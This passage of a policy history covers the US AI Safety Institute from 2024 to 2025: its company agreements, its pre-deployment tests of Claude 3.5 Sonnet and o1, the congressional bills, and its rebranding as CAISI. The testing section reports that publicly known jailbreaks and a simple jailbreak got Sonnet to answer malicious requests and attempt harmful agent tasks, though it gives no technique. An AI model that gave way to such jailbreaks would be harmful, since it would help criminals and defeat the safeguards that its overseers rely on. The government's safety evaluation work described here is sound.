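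### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would get access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The institute would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

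The memoranda were more definite than the July 2023 pledges but still relied on goodwill. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding, and NIST's announcement mentioned feedback to the companies but no power to delay a release. GovAI's complaint that test results had no set effect on a launch therefore still applied.

NIST expected the evaluations to cover "a range of risk areas", which was broad enough to include bias.

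### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes used their access to jointly test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave each company their findings before its model's release.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their testing method in the technical report on Sonnet. Staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results for faults. They then adjusted the prompts and the test software and ran the full set.

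Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the American cyber tests of o1, the model had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, because a real hacker can also keep trying.

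The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest score among the older models that the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test | Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
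| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model (100% is the most humans have managed) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These differences are mostly small. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American cyber challenges, and the best of the other models solved 14. The o1 model led by four challenges and solved three cryptography problems that no other model solved.

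One figure for o1 is doubtful. NIST's summary gives o1's apprentice score as 36%, but the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives it as 46%, equal to the best rival's score. The 36% figure matches Sonnet's score from the month before, so it may be a copying error.

The November and December scores are also hard to compare. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% at improving a machine learning model in November, but in December the best score among the models compared with o1, which included Sonnet, was 49%. The test software had presumably changed in between.

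Only the American institute published its results on biology. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, with scores from PhD-level scientists for comparison. Without extra software, Sonnet did significantly worse than the scientists on everything except reading tables in research papers. When the testers gave it tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the scientists on questions about sequences.

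The o1 model also improved with tools but, on the main measure, did worse than the scientists in four of the five categories. It matched them on 33 questions about cloning DNA when the testers asked each question 20 times and took its most common answer. The testers also rewrote some sequence questions so that o1 had to supply its own answer, and it generally did worse. Many of its mistakes were tiny, such as answering 380 for a length of 379. US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that they did not know how such scores translated into real danger, and suggested studies of how much a model helps people in an actual laboratory.

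The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. They wanted to see whether jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, would make it answer malicious requests. When the American testers made these requests without a jailbreak, 98% of its answers scored 1 out of 5 for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, most of them publicly known, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5. The institutes noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses.

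### What the tests left out

Of the present harms, fraud came closest to having its own test. For the jailbreak tests, the British institute used 46 questions from a private set about criminal activity that it had developed in consultation with the Home Office. Eight of the questions concerned fraud and identity theft. The institute also gave Sonnet agent tasks involving fraud, self-harm, violence, terrorism and cybercrime. A simple jailbreak raised the share of these tasks the model agreed to attempt from 12.9% to 84.4%.

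The American testers took their malicious requests from three categories in a public collection called HarmBench: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and illegal activities. They reported no separate figure for fraud. In the o1 report, the British institute acknowledged that it had run no automated tests of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up money or information, as in the voice-cloning scams that had worried Biden.

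Neither institute published a test of whether the two models treated people differently by race or sex, or whether they revealed personal data. OpenAI ran its own bias evaluations of o1 and listed them among its "safety evaluations", next to tests for hallucinations and resistance to jailbreaks. In this respect, OpenAI's testing was closer to Harris's use of the word "safety" than the government's testing was.

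The institute had a reason to leave bias to others. Testing whether a model can help with weapons requires experts whom few companies can easily hire. For the tests on o1, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supplied cyber specialists, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security supplied biology specialists. OpenAI could run its own bias tests without such help. But outside testing was supposed to improve on companies testing their own models, and the argument for independent checks is much the same for bias as for pathogens.

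In both reports, the institutes wrote that their results did not show whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. The institutes had little time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version.

### The National Security Memorandum and the taskforce

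In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute would lead unclassified tests of frontier models before release, including for risks involving cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks.

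The memorandum also covered present harms. Biden wrote that voluntary testing should, "as appropriate", address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, and he named privacy, discrimination and bias as examples. This gave the institute a presidential instruction covering most of Harris's spectrum, which the 2023 order had not done.

The memorandum set deadlines for a narrower range of work. Biden gave the institute 180 days to seek to test at least two frontier models for abilities that might threaten national security. These included helping with cyberattacks, speeding up work on biological or chemical weapons, and automating the development of other dangerous models. In the same period, the institute had to write guidance for developers on topics that included "societal risks", such as people using models to harass or impersonate others. Biden set no deadline for testing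 models for discrimination. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months after he left office.

On 20 November 2024 the institute announced a taskforce to carry out part of the memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
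- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The institute chaired the taskforce, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members would develop new tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The first members included no agency whose main job was to enforce civil rights or consumer law, which is unsurprising for a national security taskforce. But the institute had no similar arrangement with the civil rights offices, although the White House had said in November 2023 that the institute would advise regulators on algorithmic discrimination.

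### The San Francisco meeting

On the day of the TRAINS announcement, the United States began hosting the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Raimondo had announced in May. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) names the United States as the first chair and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations in its mission statement.

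The network's members chose three priorities: managing the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models, and assessing the risks of advanced AI systems. As in section 4 of Biden's order, synthetic content was the present harm included on the safety agenda. NIST's fact sheet on the meeting listed more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The subject suited a technical network because engineers can work on labelling and detecting deepfakes without first agreeing on what counts as fair treatment.

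The American, British and Singaporean institutes had also tried joint testing that autumn, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They ran benchmarks for mathematics, reading comprehension and performance across fourteen languages. The language benchmark touches on fairness, because a chatbot that works well only in English serves some people worse than others. NIST explained, however, that the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, and acknowledged that the benchmarks, especially the mathematics and reading ones, were probably too easy to distinguish between current models.

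### The rest of NIST and the Commerce Department

NIST addressed most of what the institute had left out of its misuse draft in the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework that applied it to generative AI. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reports that NIST released the final profile on the same day as the misuse draft. Both documents were voluntary, but a developer who followed both would have covered far more of Harris's definition than one who followed only the institute's draft.

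NIST did not always describe its job so broadly. On a page about testing, it said that evaluations had to go beyond accuracy to reflect AI's growing effects on people and society, but when it described the benchmarks it would write under the order, it referred to capabilities that could cause harm "such as cybersecurity and biosecurity".

The Commerce Department also completed the report on synthetic content that the order required. According to its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the final version went to the White House and covered techniques such as labelling AI-made content. NIST launched a challenge for researchers to develop ways to detect such content. This was useful work on a present harm, but the order gave the department no power to make companies label anything.

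The Commerce Department could require frontier developers to report to it. By the executive order's first anniversary, companies had told the department about their red-teaming results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require these reports every quarter. The rule was still a proposal at the anniversary.

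The department's review of the year is a fair guide to its priorities. It described the testing agreements, the reports from developers, the risks of models whose weights anyone can download, and a request for advice on AI models for chemistry and biology. It also covered patent guidance and a competition worth up to $100 million for research on semiconductor materials. It did not mention discrimination, privacy or fraud. The order's division of work among agencies explains some of these omissions.

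The table combines the 2024 measures with the tasks that the order had given to other departments and to regulators.

| Risk | Responsible body | Instrument | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons | US AI Safety Institute | Tests before and after release | Voluntary for developers |
| Nuclear risks from frontier models | Energy Department | Testing under the National Security Memorandum | Binding on the department; voluntary for developers |
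| Powerful models and clusters unknown to the government | Commerce Department | Reports under the Defense Production Act; proposed quarterly rule | Reports compulsory; rule not in force |
| Deliberate misuse, including intimate deepfakes | US AI Safety Institute | Draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary |
| Unlabelled AI content | Commerce Department and NIST | Report to the White House; detection challenge | None |
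| Bias and false answers from generative AI | NIST | Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary |
| Government AI that affects people's rights or safety | OMB | Minimum practices under section 10 of the order | Binding on agencies, but not on private companies |
| Biased tenant screening | Housing department | Guidance required by the order | No new duty for landlords; fair housing law still applies |
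| Bias and errors in health care | Health department | Safety programme and other steps required by the order | Binding on the department; nondiscrimination law already binds providers |
| Hiring by federal contractors | Labor Department | Guidance required by the order | Binding on the department; discrimination law already binds employers |
| AI robocalls and consumer fraud | Federal Communications Commission, Federal Trade Commission | Encouragement in the order to use existing powers | None from the order; the regulators' own rules bind companies |

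## Legislation, budgets and political opposition, 2023 to 2024

Nearly all of this work depended on Biden's order or on decisions by departments he controlled, so his successor could end it without a vote in Congress. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another. Regulations and statutes are harder to undo, since an agency normally has to consult the public before it withdraws a rule, and only Congress can repeal a law. Commerce had only proposed the rule on quarterly reports from frontier developers, which might have become a regulation in time.

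Revoking the order would not have abolished the institute, but no law had created it, so a new commerce secretary could easily close it, rename it or give it other work. MeriTalk, which mistakenly credited the order with creating the institute, wrote in the summer of 2024 that the institute's survival past the end of the year was in some doubt unless Congress authorised it. Two bills that year would have authorised it.

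### Money, staff and buildings

Congress first funded the institute in March 2024, when a package of spending bills included $10 million to set it up. Two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, welcomed the money, according to Ripon Advance. The law let NIST use "up to $10 million annually" on the institute, according to the *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025), published by Public Knowledge, a Washington consumer group.

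| Source of money | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending law, March 2024 | Up to $10 million a year for the institute | Available |
| Biden's request for fiscal year 2025, March 2024 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | Not granted; campaigners were still asking for it in May 2025 |
| Technology Modernization Fund, July 2024 | $10 million, once | Received |
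| House bill, September 2024 | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | The bill never became law |

Biden made his budget request for fiscal year 2025 two days after signing the spending law. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), NIST asked for $82.7 million and 72 posts for its AI work, up from $35 million and 28 posts. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require safe AI, described the increase as $50 million for the institute and called for more in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). But the money was also for the rest of NIST's AI research, including help for organisations using the AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST did not divide the sum between the two.

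NIST promised to evaluate three benchmarks on new test facilities in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029. Without the budget increase, it expected to evaluate none in that period. The hiring plan was broader than the institute's testing programme, with 10 of the 44 new posts for social scientists and 14 for computer scientists. NIST also wanted test methods for qualities "like safety, security, and bias".

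Instead, Congress cut NIST's overall budget for 2024 by more than a tenth and later extended the cut through 2025. Locascio, NIST's director, told a House committee in May 2024 that she had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and reduced some programmes (AIP, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, 2024). The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's work on AI but worried that its new responsibilities might distract it from its core programmes.

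NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. The agency cited an estimate by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, that about 63% of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards. *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reported that repairs would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year into the mid-2030s. In March 2024 the Washington Post described black mould, leaks, repeated blackouts and minimal staff, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. In the budget request, modernising a single building would have cost $178 million, nearly four times the increase for AI.

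Albergotti had objected that one agency could not do so many jobs well, and these conditions made the objection more practical. An institute with $10 million could hardly have tested frontier models for weapons risks and also audited hiring software, even if its leaders had wanted to.

Groups from both camps asked for more NIST funding, which they could support without agreeing on what "safety" meant. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations signed a letter urging Congress to fund NIST's AI request, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped organise it. The other organisers included Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

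### The Senate bill and the July session

Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with Young on 18 April 2024. The bill eventually had nine sponsors, four of them Republicans. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) prints the April text, struck out, above the committee's replacement, so readers can easily see what the senators removed.

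The April text would have given the institute a legal basis for work on several present harms. Its functions included:

- research on measuring privacy, along with safety, security and reliability;
- voluntary guidelines on ensuring that AI systems do not violate "privacy rights or other rights";
- tools to help agencies track incidents in which AI systems caused harm;
- guidelines on detecting and labelling AI-made content.

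The bill did not mention discrimination here, but freedom from discrimination is a right, so the institute could have written guidelines on it. The incident tracking was similar to what the order had required in health care, but it was not limited to hospitals.

The committee's replacement kept only the last of these four functions. The senators also changed the institute's task from promoting "safe" development, as in the April text, to promoting "reliable and secure" development. It would work with industry on the "reliability" of AI systems instead of addressing "risks and negative impacts". A separate testing programme, run by NIST and the Energy Department, would prioritise security weaknesses, including cyberattacks by autonomous systems and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The institute kept its name, but its duties included almost nothing from the full-spectrum definition.

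The committee had taken the bill off the agenda of a session in May, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican, then filed dozens of amendments, one of which would have replaced the whole bill (Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024)). The committee finally met on 31 July. The four most relevant amendments fared as follows:

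- **Rescinding Biden's order.** Failed by 14 votes to 12, on party lines. Cantwell objected that the order was not part of any bill before the committee, as Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports.
- **Requiring Congress to approve technology agreements with foreign governments.** Failed. Cantwell wanted more communication with lawmakers but thought the government needed flexibility.
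- **Restricting outside staff.** Adopted.
- **Banning certain federal policies on equity in AI.** Adopted.

Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) describes the staffing amendment as a ban on people linked to big technology companies working alongside AI policymakers. The version in the printed bill is much milder. It would have required temporary fellows and contractors to certify that they would not perform work reserved for government officials, and inspectors general to audit the use of these workers every year.

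The equity amendment, now section 304, went further. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to prohibit any federal policy or guidance that required, recommended or encouraged any of 13 ideas. Nine of them were about race and sex generally, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. The last four were about AI:

1. Designers should build systems equitably, to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups. (A rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage.)
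2. Developers should modify input data for the same purpose.
3. Companies should assess a system's disparate impact or effect on equity before using it.
4. Agencies should review input data to make sure a system meets their own view of "what constitutes bias or misinformation".

The ban would have affected much more than the institute, because it applied to every federal agency. It also covered recommendations, so NIST could not have defended its advice on bias as voluntary. OMB's minimum practices, which required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, would have had to change too. Deliberately treating someone worse because of race would have remained illegal, and section 304 itself barred agencies from promoting it. But a facial recognition program like the one in Harris's example of the innocent father can make more mistakes with black faces without anyone being prejudiced.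 The obvious remedy is to check its error rates by race before the police use it, and an agency that recommended such a check could have broken the new rule.

Democrats had enough votes to defeat the amendment, as they had defeated the one on Biden's order, but they allowed it to pass. They may have accepted it for the sake of the bill, or expected to remove it later. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

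### The House bill

On 9 September 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a shorter bill with Lucas and two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have required NIST to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In the bill, the sponsors almost always described the center's subject as "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". They left out privacy and fairness, which were on NIST's own list of the qualities of trustworthy AI.

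| | Senate bill, April | Senate bill, as approved in committee | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Privacy | Research and guidelines | Not among its functions | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination | Possibly, under "other rights" | Not among its functions; section 304 limits other agencies' work | Not mentioned |
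| AI-made content | Guidelines on detection and labelling | Guidelines on detection and labelling | Not mentioned |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Obernolte's bill would have had the center support research on risks "across several timescales", including demonstrable risks from the use and misuse of AI. A director who agreed with Harris might have used that phrase to justify work on present harms. But the sponsors also told the center to avoid duplicating work that NIST's laboratories did under another section of the law, the one under which NIST had written the AI Risk Management Framework. The bill would therefore have put into law roughly the division of work that Locascio described that October, with the laboratories handling bias and the institute handling advanced models.

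The guarantee was also weak. The center would have expired after six years, and no agency could have used the information a company gave the center to regulate that company. A president could still have left the center underfunded.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote on 11 September 2024. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the bill's supporters. According to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*, Lofgren called the bill strong but said it significantly underfunded the work. She was also disappointed by the new name, which she feared would cause "new confusion domestically and internationally".

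Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, proposed removing the $10 million figure so that Congress could provide more, and pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending millions more on their institutes. She then withdrew the proposal. Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough" and double what NIST had spent on all its AI work in 2024. His claim implies that NIST spent $5 million, but NIST had reported to Congress a base of $35 million for AI research, standards and testing. Lucas and NIST may have been counting different things, but by NIST's figure the center would have increased the agency's AI spending by less than a third.

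### Supporters who wanted a different institute

People at both ends of Harris's spectrum supported the institute but wanted it to do something else. The civil rights, labour and consumer groups that wrote to Raimondo in March 2024 thought it would neglect ordinary decision-making software. At the other end, Yudkowsky wanted people to treat extinction and bias as separate problems, and MIRI had asked for guidance on misalignment as well as misuse.

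The administration answered the first group mostly by assigning the work elsewhere. In the 2025 budget request, NIST described the institute's job as measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, and listed support for the AI Risk Management Framework under a separate heading. The request covered work on bias and included posts for social scientists, so officials could fairly say that NIST as a whole was dealing with the problem. But this arrangement did not address the signatories' main argument, that an institute practised in auditing simple systems would be better at auditing advanced ones. When Congress refused the money, NIST lost posts, including those for social scientists.

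The institute had published tests for cyberattacks and laboratory biology but none for bias, which was the best reply to those who feared dilution of its mission. The bills would have reassured them further. On the day of the July session, Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) commended the senators for advancing their bill, to which they had just attached section 304. In September, Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) strongly endorsed the House version.

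The House bill covers misuse, security and "undesirable system behaviors" but does not explicitly mention a system escaping human control.

### The campaign against the order

Trump pledged during the campaign to repeal Executive Order 14110, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised the same, calling the order dangerous because it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The first complaint was most relevant to the duties on frontier developers, the order's main new burden on private companies. The second could only apply to the provisions on equity and civil rights.

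Cruz set out the case more fully in his opening statement on 31 July, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the power and danger of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the bureaucracy that results. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the officials who are supposed to oversee it. He said the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that heavy regulation would protect large companies from competition and drive innovation to China.

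Cruz mocked the idea that a new bureaucracy would protect the public from disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". Harris had grouped present harms with catastrophic risks so that people worried about either would support action on both. Cruz used the same grouping to make both worries look equally exaggerated.

Cruz's evidence was stronger on some points than on others. AI companies did support the institute. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and Kelly at the White House, which partly supports his description, reported by MeriTalk, of a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from big tech. But Tabassi, the institute's chief technology officer, came from NIST, and none of the institute's actions in 2024 were binding on companies. The order's reporting rule also did not obviously protect big firms from small ones, because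 its general threshold was so high that a start-up would have had to spend as much as a large company to reach it.

Senator J.D. Vance, who became Trump's running mate, made a similar argument about competition, telling a Senate hearing that over-regulation would help only established technology companies (Basu 2024, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*). This objection is stronger against future rules than against the one Biden adopted, which collected reports from a few companies. The government may later require licences, which would favour firms that already have compliance departments.

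The reporting rule was also open to a legal objection. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a national defence statute, in peacetime to collect information continually from companies whose main products were commercial software. One could argue that this would let a president demand reports from almost any industry by finding a military use for its products. The best answer is that Biden asked about weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, which are defence matters whatever the company sells, and did not use the Act to stop anyone from training or releasing a model. The objection does not concern equity, so a critic could have accepted all the civil rights provisions and still thought Biden was stretching the statute.

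Critics of the equity provisions objected to officials deciding what counts as fair. Cruz complained that NIST's profile for generative AI treated misinformation, environmental damage and the "amplification and exacerbation of historical, societal and systemic biases" as extraordinary risks. On this view, government advice on bias is really political advice, and companies that want to please the government will change their products to follow it. Google's embarrassment over Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers made this easier to believe, though the mistake was Google's own and NIST had not asked for such images. The argument is weakest for measurable errors, such as false matches in facial recognition, which NIST had been studying for decades when Biden took office.

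Cruz was willing to legislate on particular harms from both parts of Harris's spectrum, but not on the spectrum as a whole. In the same speech he promoted the Take It Down Act, his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, aimed at people who create and publish fake explicit images of real people. It would also have required technology companies to remove the images after a complaint. The committee approved it that day. The bill would have done much more for the woman in Harris's speech whose partner threatened her with deepfakes than Biden's order, which offered a report and guidance. Cruz supported it as a "tailored solution to a real problem", and he also named cybersecurity weaknesses as a risk to guard against immediately.

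Some observers on the right expected the two parts to have different futures. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote in November 2024 that many Republicans had turned against "the AI safety movement" because they considered it a progressive cultural cause or a form of censorship by big technology companies. But he thought a Republican administration would allow "focused work on major AI risks" in a way that a Democratic one could not. In March, the person who attended the National AI Advisory Committee meeting had worried that the broad definition would discredit the work on catastrophe. Ball was suggesting that this damage might be reversible once the definition was gone.

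### Why neither bill passed

The senators approved their bill just before the August recess of an election year, and the law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), considered passage unlikely in that Congress. The firm thought Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, probably hoped to attach AI provisions to legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year, such as a spending bill.

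The two chambers also had to agree on a text. A spokesperson for the House committee's Republicans said they had left out the Senate bill's provisions on testing facilities, prize competitions and international work because NIST could already do these things. Democratic staff thought the bills differed most in how far the institute's mission focused on safety and misuse, but believed negotiators could resolve the differences. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) pointed out that the Senate text told "the Director" to establish the institute without specifying which director, although elsewhere the word meant the head of the National Science Foundation.

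Basu reports that industry groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others kept pressing Congress after the election to fund the institute and make it permanent. Rounds praised NIST's ability to provide technical services to the whole government, and Martin Heinrich, the Democratic leader of the Senate's AI caucus, saw "relative consensus" in the Senate that its role mattered. But Trump had won and Cruz was about to take over the Commerce Committee, so Republicans who liked the institute could wait and write a law that suited the new president.

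If either bill had passed, it would have protected the institute better than it protected Harris's definition. Trump could still have revoked the order and ended most of the federal work on discrimination and privacy in AI that Biden had started. The Senate version would have required him to ban some of that work.

Cantwell's committee formally reported its bill to the full Senate on 18 December 2024, the last action listed in GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The Congressional Budget Office sent lawmakers its cost estimate for the House bill the same day, according to its *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump took office.

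## The institute after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other measures. The revocation ended the instruction under which the Commerce Department had collected reports from frontier developers and removed the order behind its proposed rule on quarterly reports. The AI Safety Institute was not on the list of cancelled measures, because no order had created it, and it kept its name for another four months.

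### A new policy and a review of the old one

In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). He made it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order uses an existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence but does not define ideological bias.

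The order does not mention discrimination, privacy or fraud. It also does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, except as implied by "national security". The word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

Trump told his White House advisers for science, for national security, and for AI and cryptocurrency to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They had to identify any action that was inconsistent with the new policy or might obstruct it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. If this took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

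This review favoured some of Biden's measures over others. An official who wanted to keep one had to argue that it did not hinder American dominance, and preventing harm counted only if the harm affected one of the three aims. Testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks was easy to defend. An official could argue that treating tenants fairly promotes human flourishing, but that was harder to argue to a national security adviser.

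### Paris and the threatened cuts

Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. On 11 February Vance, now vice president, spoke at an international AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported that he called for less regulation and that the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI.

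Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Fortune reported, said the institute would no longer focus on bias or AI-made disinformation. The centre-left Labour Party had governed Britain since July 2024, so a change of governing party does not explain the decision.

In Washington the institute's survival was in doubt. On 20 February Fortune discussed the possibility that layoffs at NIST would gut it. The institute was particularly exposed because it was little more than a year old and most of its staff were recent hires, who have the least protection in federal employment. But Howard Lutnick, confirmed as commerce secretary on 18 February, had praised NIST, and its AI work in particular, at his Senate hearing, where he said it had "some of the greatest scientists in the world".

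### The consortium agreements

The first detailed evidence of what the new policy meant for the institute came from the cooperative research agreement that members of its consortium had to sign. NIST sent them an updated version in early March. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

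The added phrase repeats two of the three aims in Executive Order 14179 almost word for word, which suggests that whoever edited the agreement was working from the order. After the deletions, the list no longer included the specialties of researchers who study runaway AI systems or of those who study biased hiring software.

NIST's new agreement also dropped the development of tools to authenticate content, track its origin and label what AI had made. This was a bigger break with the institute's own work than removing fairness, because the institute had done more on AI-made content than on any other present harm. According to Biometric Update, the earlier agreement had also strongly encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models.

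An agreement of this kind governs what partners contribute, so a university could still study bias with its own money, and a member could keep its expertise in fairness without offering it to NIST. The new priority was difficult to put into practice because NIST had given its partners no definition of ideological bias to measure, whereas a tester can measure whether a face recognition program makes more errors with one group than another. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, at an agency that had long guarded its reputation as apolitical. Cruz had complained the year before that government advice on bias was political. The agreement did not remove politics from the subject, since officials were still asking scientists to look for bias, but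 of a different kind.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the center in its title as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The table compares his plan with the texts with which the Biden administration founded the institute in November 2023.

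| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Inside NIST | Kept |
| Testing | Evaluations of the most advanced models | Evaluations of commercial AI systems | Kept |
| Companies' part | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
| Dangerous capabilities | To evaluate and reduce | Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Kept and spelled out |
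| Discrimination, privacy, transparency | Technical guidance for regulators, in the White House version | Absent | Dropped |
| AI-made content | Authentication and watermarking | Absent | Dropped |
| Rival countries' AI | Absent | Assessing its abilities, hidden flaws and use for foreign influence | Added |
| Regulation abroad | Absent | Guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules | Added |

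The institute's testing continued almost unchanged. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would keep writing guidance and evaluating systems for safety and vulnerabilities, with more attention to what commercial AI could achieve. Lutnick cut the parts of the remit that concerned present harms, but the institute had promised work on most of these and done little of it.

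"Demonstrable", a word Obernolte's 2024 bill had also used, is an odd description of what remained. It presumably excludes the speculative dangers that Cruz had called "all theoretical". But taken literally, it describes wrongful arrests and fake nude photographs much better than it describes an AI-assisted biological attack, which nobody had demonstrated. All of Lutnick's examples came from the frontier end of Harris's spectrum.

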